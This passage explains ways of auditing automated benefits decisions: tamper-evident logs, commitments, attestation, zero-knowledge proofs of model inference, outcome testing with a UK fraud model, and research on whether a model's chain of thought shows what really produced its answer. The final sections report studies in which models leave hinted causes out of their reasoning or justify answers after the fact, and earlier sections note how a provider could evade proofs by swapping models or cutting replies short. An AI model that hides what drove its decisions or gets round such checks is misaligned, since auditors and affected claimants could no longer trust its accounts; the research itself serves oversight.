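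*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this approach to entire AI systems. It proposes a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee may be a formal proof covering all inputs, which anyone with a proof checker could confirm, or an upper limit on the probability of harm. For CalFresh, the specification might be that the software never ends the benefit of an eligible household. With a proof of this, an auditor would not need to check each decision against the specification. But the proof would depend on the world model, which would have to describe how households earn money, how they report it and how often official records are wrong. If the model treated every payment report as belonging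 to the person whose file contains it, the agency could end a man's benefit because of payments to someone else, and the proof would still be valid.

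## Tamper-evident records and proofs of computation

None of the designs described so far would reveal that an employee had changed the San Diego man's estimated hours in August, because each would work from the altered file. Cryptographers have tools for detecting such changes, and some also let an outsider check a calculation without seeing everything in it.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, argue that an auditor can verify that an agency followed a fixed, announced procedure without seeing all of it. They call this condition **procedural regularity**, and they want an agency to be able to guarantee four things:

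1. It used the same policy for every decision.
2. It settled the whole policy, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whose cases would come up.
3. The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
4. No interested party controlled any random choice.

The article disputes the common view among legal scholars that transparency, such as publishing source code, would solve the problem. Publishing the code can help tax cheats avoid audits and can expose trade secrets or personal data. A person who reads the published rule can also still wonder whether an official singled her out. If the program makes random choices, an official can rerun it until it gives the result he wants, and the code will show no sign of it. Kroll and colleagues think agencies can rule out such abuses, but only if they design their systems to do so from the start.

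### Hashes, chains and signatures

A **hash** is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 letters and digits. Anyone with the file can recalculate its hash. A tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A **hash chain** links the entries in a log by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash. The toy version below multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The last column shows the result if an employee changes the hours from 14 to 20 in August.

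| Entry | Hash in June | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit: $900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2. Expected weekly hours: 14 | 900 × 7 + 14 = 6,314 → 314 | 900 × 7 + 20 = 6,320 → 320 |
| 3. Income limit: $2,082 | 314 × 7 + 2,082 = 4,280 → 280 | 320 × 7 + 2,082 = 4,322 → 322 |

If the employee changes only the hours, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash of 314. If he replaces that hash with 320, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depended on 314. If he recalculates entry 3's hash too, the log is consistent again, but it ends in 322 instead of 280. An auditor will notice the change only if she received the number 280 in June.

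A hash chain therefore proves that a log has not changed since someone outside the agency received its latest hash, and the auditor has to trust whoever kept that copy. It does not prove that the entries were true or that the county logged everything. The toy hash is far too weak for real use, since an entry of 1,014 hours would also give 314.

A **digital signature** shows who vouched for a hash. The signer uses a secret key to make the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If the county signs the number 280, it cannot later deny signing it. The auditor must still trust that nobody has stolen the key and that the signer was honest. A dishonest county could rewrite its log in August, sign it and date it June. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for checking commercial language models, Song (2026) rejects signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating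 the customer wants to detect. It would help more if an outside body, such as the state's hearings division, signed and dated the hash in June.

### Committing to a model version

Kroll and colleagues compare a **commitment** to a document in a sealed envelope. To make one, an agency typically combines a file with a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash, and the agency cannot change them undetected. When it later reveals the file and the random number, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. Without the random number, an outsider could discover a value such as a person's income by hashing every plausible figure until one matched.

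An agency could commit to its decision software in the same way and publish the commitment in a newspaper or the Federal Register to establish the date. For a learned model, the committed file has to include everything that affects the result. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, an auditing system that commits to the model's weights together with the compiled calculation and its lookup tables. After any update, even a recalibration, the model no longer matches the commitment.

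A commitment proves that the agency had this exact model on that date. But the agency could have committed to gibberish, or could lose the random number needed to open the commitment. Kroll and colleagues note that an auditor would then know that the agency had misbehaved but not how, and a court could assume that the missing file would have counted against the agency.

The auditor must also trust that the agency used the model it committed to. A dishonest agency could keep committing to the audited model while running a different one on real applicants. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap.

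### Hardware that identifies the running code

Trusted hardware can narrow this gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called **attestation**, the processor hashes the code as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can then compare the signed hash with the approved program's hash.

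Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved code, but not that the agency supplied the right facts. It adds little computing time. In the image-recognition experiments that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, the calculation took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long with attestation. But the auditor must trust the manufacturer, its firmware and the chip's resistance to physical attack, and a single flaw can destroy both secrecy and integrity.

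In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already had supporting commercial technology, but they were ready to use only if the organisation running the model cooperated. A county may not cooperate fully because it has an interest in passing its audit, even though it is far less adversarial than a hostile state.

### Proving a result without revealing the inputs

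A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces an auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the county would publish commitments to its decision policy, the man's data and the decision. It would then prove that applying the policy to the data gives the decision. The public could check this proof without learning his income, and a court could later order the county to open all three commitments. A decision-maker could also prove facts about its policy, such as that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed a credit score.

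The auditor no longer has to trust a chip maker or the county's account of the calculation, but still has to trust the mathematics, the software that checks the proof and, for some methods, a one-time setup procedure. The proof does not show that the data in B is correct.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main technique, called sumcheck. It suits neural networks because most of their work consists of adding up products. Suppose the agency has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and states that they total 17:

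1. The agency reports the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9. The auditor checks that they add up to 17.
2. These totals define the line 8 + x, which equals 8 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. The auditor picks a random point, say x = 4, where the line equals 12.
3. The agency combines the halves at the same point, which gives 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1 and 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. The auditor checks that these add up to 12.
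4. Another random point reduces −1 and 13 to a single number, which the auditor checks against the commitment.

If the agency had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to misreport the total of one half, for example as 10 instead of 9. Its line would then have been 8 + 2x, which meets the true line only at x = 0. At almost any other point, the agency would have had to defend another false total, until the check against the commitment failed. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions that are not sums, the agency proves that each input appears with its output in a fixed table. Zero-knowledge versions also hide the intermediate numbers, which would otherwise reveal something about the data.

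### What an agent's record should hold

These tools protect whatever the agency puts in the record, so the record's contents matter. For a rule-based program, the record needs little more than the program's version and the household's figures, but a language-model agent depends on much more. Song lists the parts of a model's configuration and input that determine a response, including some that customers never see. A benefits agency would also need to keep the legal sources, the reason for the review and anything staff changed.

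| Part of the record | Contents in the San Diego case |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, number format, and the version of the software that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Instructions | The agency's hidden prompt and templates |
| Selection | What brought the case up for review, including any risk score |
| Case file | The exact documents the model received |
| Rules | The income limits and regulations it retrieved, with their dates |
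| Random choices | The rule for choosing each token, and the seed |
| Output | Every token, including hidden reasoning, and why the model stopped |
| Tools | Each query to the payment database, and the reply |
| People | The caseworker's edits and approval |

The record needs to include the replies from tools, which are easy to overlook. If the agency stored only its query to the payment database, someone who reran the case in September would retrieve September's payments instead of the ones the system originally used. The full record contains private data, but the agency can keep it in its own files and give outsiders only the hashes.

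### Why a rerun can give a different answer

An auditor who uses this record to rerun the model may get a different decision. One reason is that language models usually choose each token partly at random. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all of a program's random choices from one recorded number, the seed, so that anyone can repeat them. The agency should not pick the seed itself, because it could try thousands of seeds until the model wrote "ineligible".

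Even with the same seed, the arithmetic can differ. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) explains that a model's results vary with the order of additions, the low-level software and the number of requests the computer processes together. If this changes one token, every later token can change too. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, since an honest county could rerun the man's case with identical inputs and get different reasons, or conceivably a different decision.

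Solberg's system, Sable, avoids the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding, so that every run gives the same result. The conversion loses some accuracy. When both versions of one model picked the most likely next token, they chose the same one at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The agency would have to make its real decisions with the converted model, since the proof does not cover the original.

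Song leaves the model unchanged and checks random parts of its calculation, allowing for normal rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that providers who want to save money usually swap or shrink the whole model, which the checks would catch. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even 10% is too loose for a benefits decision, because changing "eligible" to "ineligible" may take only one token.

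### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs for small models are already practical. Scaramuzza and colleagues proved single predictions on a desktop computer in under a second, though making each prediction took only a few millionths of a second. Proving the output of a language model is much harder. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, addresses the concern that providers might secretly use smaller models to cut costs. Its system took about 22 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Later systems handle much larger models. The best known is FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

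The table gives recent figures for zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, and FlashProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, and Solberg reports the figures for FlashProve.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps | Logistic regression, 110 parameters | One prediction | 0.6 s | 33 KB | 0.16 s |
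| ZKMLOps | Neural network, 7,800 parameters | One prediction | 0.7 s | 21 KB | 0.15 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | Window of 1,024 tokens | about 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | — |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and input length. FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

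The two newest systems, Sable and FlashProve, prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply, along with the random choices and the point where the model stopped. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it still accepts a reply that has been cut short. If the model's notice ended with the man's right to a hearing, the agency could cut that sentence and still have a valid proof.

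FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable does not. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a private model's weights, and intends Sable for models with public weights.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. This may not matter much to a benefits agency, since Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, far less than a few minutes of a caseworker's time. Storage might be a bigger problem, since Sable's proofs for 100,000 decisions of that length would take up about 14 terabytes. Longer cases also take longer to prove. Sable needs 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and an agent that reads a thick file and queries several databases could easily exceed that length.

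Researchers are looking for methods that need less computing power. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of about 7 KB for each layer of a small model and links the layers with hashes, so many computers can work on the proofs at once. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only the values along a path through the network. An auditor can check the result in about 12 milliseconds, but sees some of the weights and gets evidence about only part of the calculation.

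An agency could also record all its decisions in a hash chain and prove only a sample of them. If an auditor picked 1% at random after the agency had finalized the log, the auditor would probably miss a single decision made by the wrong model. If the agency had used the wrong model 300 times, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those decisions.

### Proving that the wrong rule ran

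The main objection to all these methods is that a wrong or unlawful calculation can also have a valid proof. If the county's software used last year's income limit or counted the man's age against him, a zero-knowledge proof would still confirm that it had carried out that calculation correctly. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a policy good, and that software can match its specification even when the specification is unlawful.

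Kim (2017) replied to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, a county could prove that its scoring software never saw an applicant's race, but the software could still learn from records of past investigations that had singled out one neighbourhood.

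A secure record can also preserve bad judgments. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) have programs, language models and people vote on whether an AI system's reasoning is sound, and record the verdicts on a blockchain, a hash chain copied across many computers. The verdicts were 72.4% accurate in tests, so more than a quarter of the tamper-proof entries would be wrong. Song likewise says that FlashProve-Next doesn't guarantee that outside data is true. A proof that a model wrote the seven-step justification also doesn't show that those steps produced the decision.

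Defenders of these methods can reply that an auditor has to know which rule the agency used before judging whether that rule was lawful. Without tamper-evident records or proofs of computation, the auditor might examine a rule the agency never applied. A county that committed to its reasons in June cannot substitute better ones before a hearing in September. If a software vendor committed to a model in June and switched to a cheaper one in July, it could not prove that August's decisions came from the original model.

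A proof about one decision could still fail to reveal the use of the scoring software imagined for San Diego. The county could use the software to select the man, then run the committed income test on him and honestly prove the result. To detect this, the auditor would need commitments for every household, including those that kept their benefits. The county would then be unable to prove that the neighbour with the same income and a low risk score had kept her benefit because of the income test.

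## Judging a system by its results instead of its reasons

The designs described so far all give an auditor some account of how a system works or reaches its decisions. Some researchers think auditors should test the system's results instead. To judge the scoring software imagined for San Diego, an auditor could ignore its code and its reasons and count how many of the households it picked had received too much money. She could then compare that count with the count for households picked by caseworkers or at random.

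### The argument from medicine

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) uses the term "Validation View" for the position that doctors may rely on an opaque system once it has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. Holm cites the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi for this argument.

London argued in 2019 for judging a system by its results instead of its reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer,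 but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not.

London adds that an experienced doctor's judgment is about as hard to inspect as a neural network. The doctor can give reasons afterwards, but those may not be what led to the diagnosis. Software at least has error rates that people can measure and reduce. London therefore wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate, with trials against ordinary care before release and regular checks afterwards.

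London's argument is about fields such as medicine, where people don't understand the underlying causes. He accepts that structural engineers can and should explain why a bridge will stand. Deciding CalFresh eligibility is more like structural engineering, because officials wrote the rules that determine the right answer. Predicting which households will receive overpayments is more like medicine.

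In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. Holm reports that they wanted developers to validate systems on many populations, and to show that patients do better and that no marginalised group suffers disproportionately. Critics of explanations also point to heat maps, which show which part of a lung scan influenced the output but not which feature of that part mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was a sign of whatever they already suspected.

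Explanations can also make people less careful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi cited a study where people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they couldn't. But she thought explanations could help auditors check for bias, and she wanted those audits to be aggressive.

Some lawyers take a similar view of explanations. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations of credit decisions a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can comply with the law by sending figures that the applicant can't use. He notes that nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired. He proposes a legal justification instead, so he supports the criticism of explanations but not the proposal to replace them with tests.

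The medical standard is also demanding, and few AI systems have met it. *AI in Medicine* (2025) cites a review that found only 86 randomised trials in the field, more than two-thirds of which were too small or had questionable methods. A hospital that stops requiring explanations may have little trial evidence to use instead.

### How auditors test results

Developers usually start with **held-out accuracy**. They set aside some past cases before training, then count how often the trained model gets them right. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases. But the held-out cases normally come from the same places and years as the training data, so *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* also recommends testing on data from elsewhere and on new cases as they arrive. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found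 that tests on outside data were uncommon in its field.

A model can do well on held-out cases and still be dangerous. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who urgently needed treatment. Researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the testers should have validated it for the decision the hospital wanted to make. This is fair, but the testers would first have had to notice that predicting deaths under normal care was different from deciding whom to send home, and the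 readable model made that easy to see.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose a system makes 100,000 benefits decisions with 98% accuracy, which leaves 2,000 errors. The table shows two ways those errors could be distributed if 10,000 of the households have irregular earnings.

| Households | Decisions | Errors if spread evenly | Errors if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
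| Regular earnings | 90,000 | 1,800 (2%) | 900 (1%) |
| Irregular earnings | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |

In the last column, a household with irregular earnings is 11 times as likely as other households to get a wrong decision. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the system wrongly withheld food money from eligible people or paid it to ineligible ones. If 2,000 of the households were ineligible, a program that approved everyone would be 98% accurate but would identify none of the ineligible households.

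Auditors calculate **error rates by group**. For each group, they measure the share of eligible people the system rejects and the share of ineligible people it approves. Some laws already require broadly similar audits, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A **paired test** changes one attribute and nothing else. An auditor could submit 1,000 files twice, once with the claimant's age as 30 and once as 60. If the software always treats identical files identically, a single pair with different results proves that age changed that decision. A language model may give different results for identical files, so the auditor has to count how often each age does worse. Suppose 40 pairs have different results, and the 60-year-old does worse in 30 of them. If age made no difference, the expected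 number would be about 20, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 450 tests.

Paired tests provide evidence about what caused a decision without anyone inspecting the model's internals. But other entries may carry the same information as the one being changed. If an auditor changes a claimant's age to 30 and leaves 40 years of work history in place, the claimant is not realistic. Changing the work history too would mean the auditor is no longer testing age alone.

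**Monitoring after release** repeats these tests on new decisions. Software that passed in September could fail in October, when the CalFresh income limits change.

### A British fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published an audit of this kind, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, and a model scores those requests for fraud risk. An employee reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay, without seeing the score or knowing that a model made the referral. The audit covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, when DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

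DWP also sent employees a control sample, which combined randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Employees found fraud 2.9 times as often among the high-risk requests as in the control sample. "In equal proportions" presumably means that DWP sampled both kinds at the same rate, because if half of the control sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded 2 without some later adjustment.

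DWP then compared how often the model referred people in each group, and how often employees refused payment after a referral, with the same rates for a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, and DWP describes any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
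| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred the youngest claimants more often, and employees refused more of those referrals, which DWP takes as a sign that the model was finding real fraud. The model also referred claimants aged 55 to 65 more often, at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but employees refused a smaller share of these referrals. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to go through a review and then get the money anyway. DWP advises caution about the figure of 49.24 for the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of the data.

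Whether the result for non-UK nationals is fair depends on what one thinks fairness requires. Employees refused about the same share of referrals in both groups, so a referral was equally good evidence of fraud in each. But non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to face a review and then receive the money. When fraud rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can simultaneously equalise the reliability of its referrals, the risk to honest claimants and the share of fraud it catches. An auditor has to make a value judgement about which of these matters most.

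DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It kept the model but promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It also pointed out that honest claimants whom the model referred typically waited only one extra day. The savings were modest too, at an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

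The audit detected a problem with older claimants that no individual claimant could have found. However, age was the only legally protected characteristic it measured, because too few of the high-risk claimants had answered the department's equality questions. An internal analysis from February 2024 had also covered disability and marital status and found significant disparities in both. Campaigners obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request, and Computer Weekly reported its findings in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

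The ratios also don't show why the model referred so many older people or whether it used nationality as an input. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, went back to DWP for assurances about nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### Three objections

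A person who loses a benefit can reasonably demand reasons specific to her case. Holm describes an AI system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this treatment would be better for her than the alternatives, so they can't properly decide together. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that patient and doctor should make together. Likewise, knowing that the software was right 98% of the time would not have helped the man in San Diego much at his hearing. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, anyone who decides by a probability threshold accepts in advance that some decisions will be wrong.

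Defenders of testing can answer that the agency should both test the system and send each person a notice. Tests would show whether the system works, and the notice would give the person legal grounds to dispute. Testing also protects people who never appeal, because no hearing would find the errors in their cases. This answers most of the objection, though the grounds in the notice may not be what caused the decision.

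Another objection is that the right answer is often unknown or defined by the decision itself. DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee then refuses the payment, so even a wrongful refusal counts as a correct referral. According to DWP's technical record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model learned from the outcomes of past requests, so it may have learned to repeat past mistakes. Lenders, similarly, never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

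Careful design can reduce this problem. DWP's employees don't see the risk score, so it can't sway them. A lender could approve a random few of the applicants its model would refuse and see who repays. A benefits agency could have independent experts re-decide a random sample of cases from the original documents. But blind review doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the employees all misread a rule, the model will learn their misreading and the audit will count the resulting errors as correct decisions. Someone has to compare the grounds for the decisions with the law to find the mistake.

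A random sample is also likely to miss rare failures. Suppose the software confuses people who share a name and gets ten decisions in every 100,000 wrong as a result. An auditor who checks 1,000 decisions at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing any of these errors. She can improve her odds by inventing difficult cases, such as two men with the same name or an income one dollar over the limit, and running thousands of them through the software. Complaints and appeals will reveal some other failures. But invented cases only test for problems that somebody has thought of, whereas a person reading a short list of rules might immediately notice a wrong income limit.

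### Where results are enough

The case for judging a system by its results is strongest when it makes many similar decisions, the right answers soon become known from an independent source, and no law requires the decisions to rest on particular grounds. Reading medical scans often meets these conditions. The case is also stronger when a person makes the final decision. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found convincing arguments against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

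The case for judging a system by its results is weakest when the law defines a correct decision by the reasons for it, when the outcome depends on the decision itself, or when one mistake does serious harm. Ending someone's food benefit meets at least the first and last of these conditions.

Choosing which households to review is better suited to outcome testing, if the agency also checks a random sample of the households it did not choose. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to pick existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Outcome tests could show whether the model picks better than chance and which claimants it selects unnecessarily. Any claimant who lost money after a review would still need reasons they could check.

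## Does the written reasoning show what produced the decision?

A language model could write the reasons claimants need after a review. Given the San Diego file, it could produce the seven-step justification in seconds, and every figure could be right. But suppose the file also contained the household's risk score, and the model would have let the man keep his benefit if the score had been low. The seven steps would still justify the decision, but they would misstate why the model made it, because they leave out the score.

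Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against taking a model's written reasoning at face value in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept that a chain of thought is useful for communication and monitoring, but argue against treating it as an explanation without further tests. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. About 22% of the papers, including three of the 13 on law and finance, presented methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

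### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They divide this definition into four conditions, and the San Diego justification could fail any of them.

| Condition | Meaning | How the justification could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | The model still answers "ineligible" if someone edits the fifth step to say that unemployment benefit does not count |
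| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated steps | The risk score settled the answer, and the model wrote the income calculation to fit |
| Completeness | The account includes every critical cause | The income mattered, but so did the man's age, which the text leaves out |
| Soundness | The steps meet standards such as logic and law | The text applies an expired income limit |

Completeness requires a record only of the causes that matter, not of every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, yet they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. An auditor should assess soundness separately, since a true account can describe a bad decision.

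Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express similar conditions as quantities that a computer can estimate. Let P be the prompt, including the case file, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The text is complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

If the written reasoning shows everything that produced the decision, someone who has read it learns nothing more about the decision from the file. Suppose the model writes the same evenly balanced text for 100 borderline claimants, then ends benefits for the 50 whose files contain high risk scores. A reader can only guess at each decision from the text but can predict all of them once given the scores, so the text is missing one bit of information per case.

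Jia and colleagues add that the text should be sufficient, meaning that reading it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, and necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. A text can meet one condition and fail another. For example, it may predict the answer perfectly even though the model never used it.

### How researchers test an account

A single justification doesn't reveal whether it meets these conditions, so researchers change something and see what happens.

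Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning shows what produced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, a complete account should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length is not evidence that an account is complete.

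In another test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order and instead argued for whatever answer the model had chosen.

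Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, or insert errors into it, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. Sometimes the model makes the error itself. For example, it may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. An auditor can catch this by redoing the arithmetic, without access to the model.

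All of these models are now obsolete, but the tests are still in use. The most useful test for an agency is to change a factor described as decisive in the written reasoning. If the San Diego justification gives an income above $2,082 as the deciding factor, the auditor can resubmit the file with an income below that limit. If the model still answers "ineligible", the stated ground was not decisive. If the answer changes, income mattered, though something else may have mattered too. To check whether the risk score also mattered, she could then restore the income and lower only that score. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to pass this kind of test by rewarding descriptions of a model's behaviour that match what it does on related cases.

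Each test has limits. A planted hint shows only whether the model reports that hint. A model may change its answer after its written reasoning is edited because the new text looks unlike anything it would write, not because the edited step mattered.

### Answers that settle early

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues applied these tests to three newer open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. Confidence in an answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

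Before the jump, the models often considered other answers and dropped them, so this part of the text reflected actual reasoning. After it, the answer rarely changed, even though the models kept expressing doubts and rechecking. Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after writing 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

The researchers then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to five. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the errors came before the jump and 95% if they came after. When they changed half, it stayed the same in 27% of runs if the errors came before and 72% if they came after. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, which is slightly too strong, since changing half of the later numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison was also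 uneven, because a model with errors in its early steps had no later text in which to correct them.

An auditor with access to the model could cut the San Diego justification short in the same way. If the model already answers "ineligible" after the first step, which covers how the case came up for review, the six steps about income probably did not decide the case. This would not prove that the risk score decided it, because the model might have compared the income with the limit while it read the file.

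The study also left out questions that a model could answer correctly without written reasoning. Barez and colleagues expect chains of thought to be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps. An income test is easy for a current model, so it is especially risky to assume that the written steps produced a routine benefits decision.

### Scores that depend on the scorer

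*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but about 28.6% of the final answers, so a claimant who received only the final answer would usually not learn of the hint.

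These percentages depend heavily on how one judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second sent texts without a matching phrase to a panel of three language models. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of texts each method counted as faithful.

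| Model | Phrase search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

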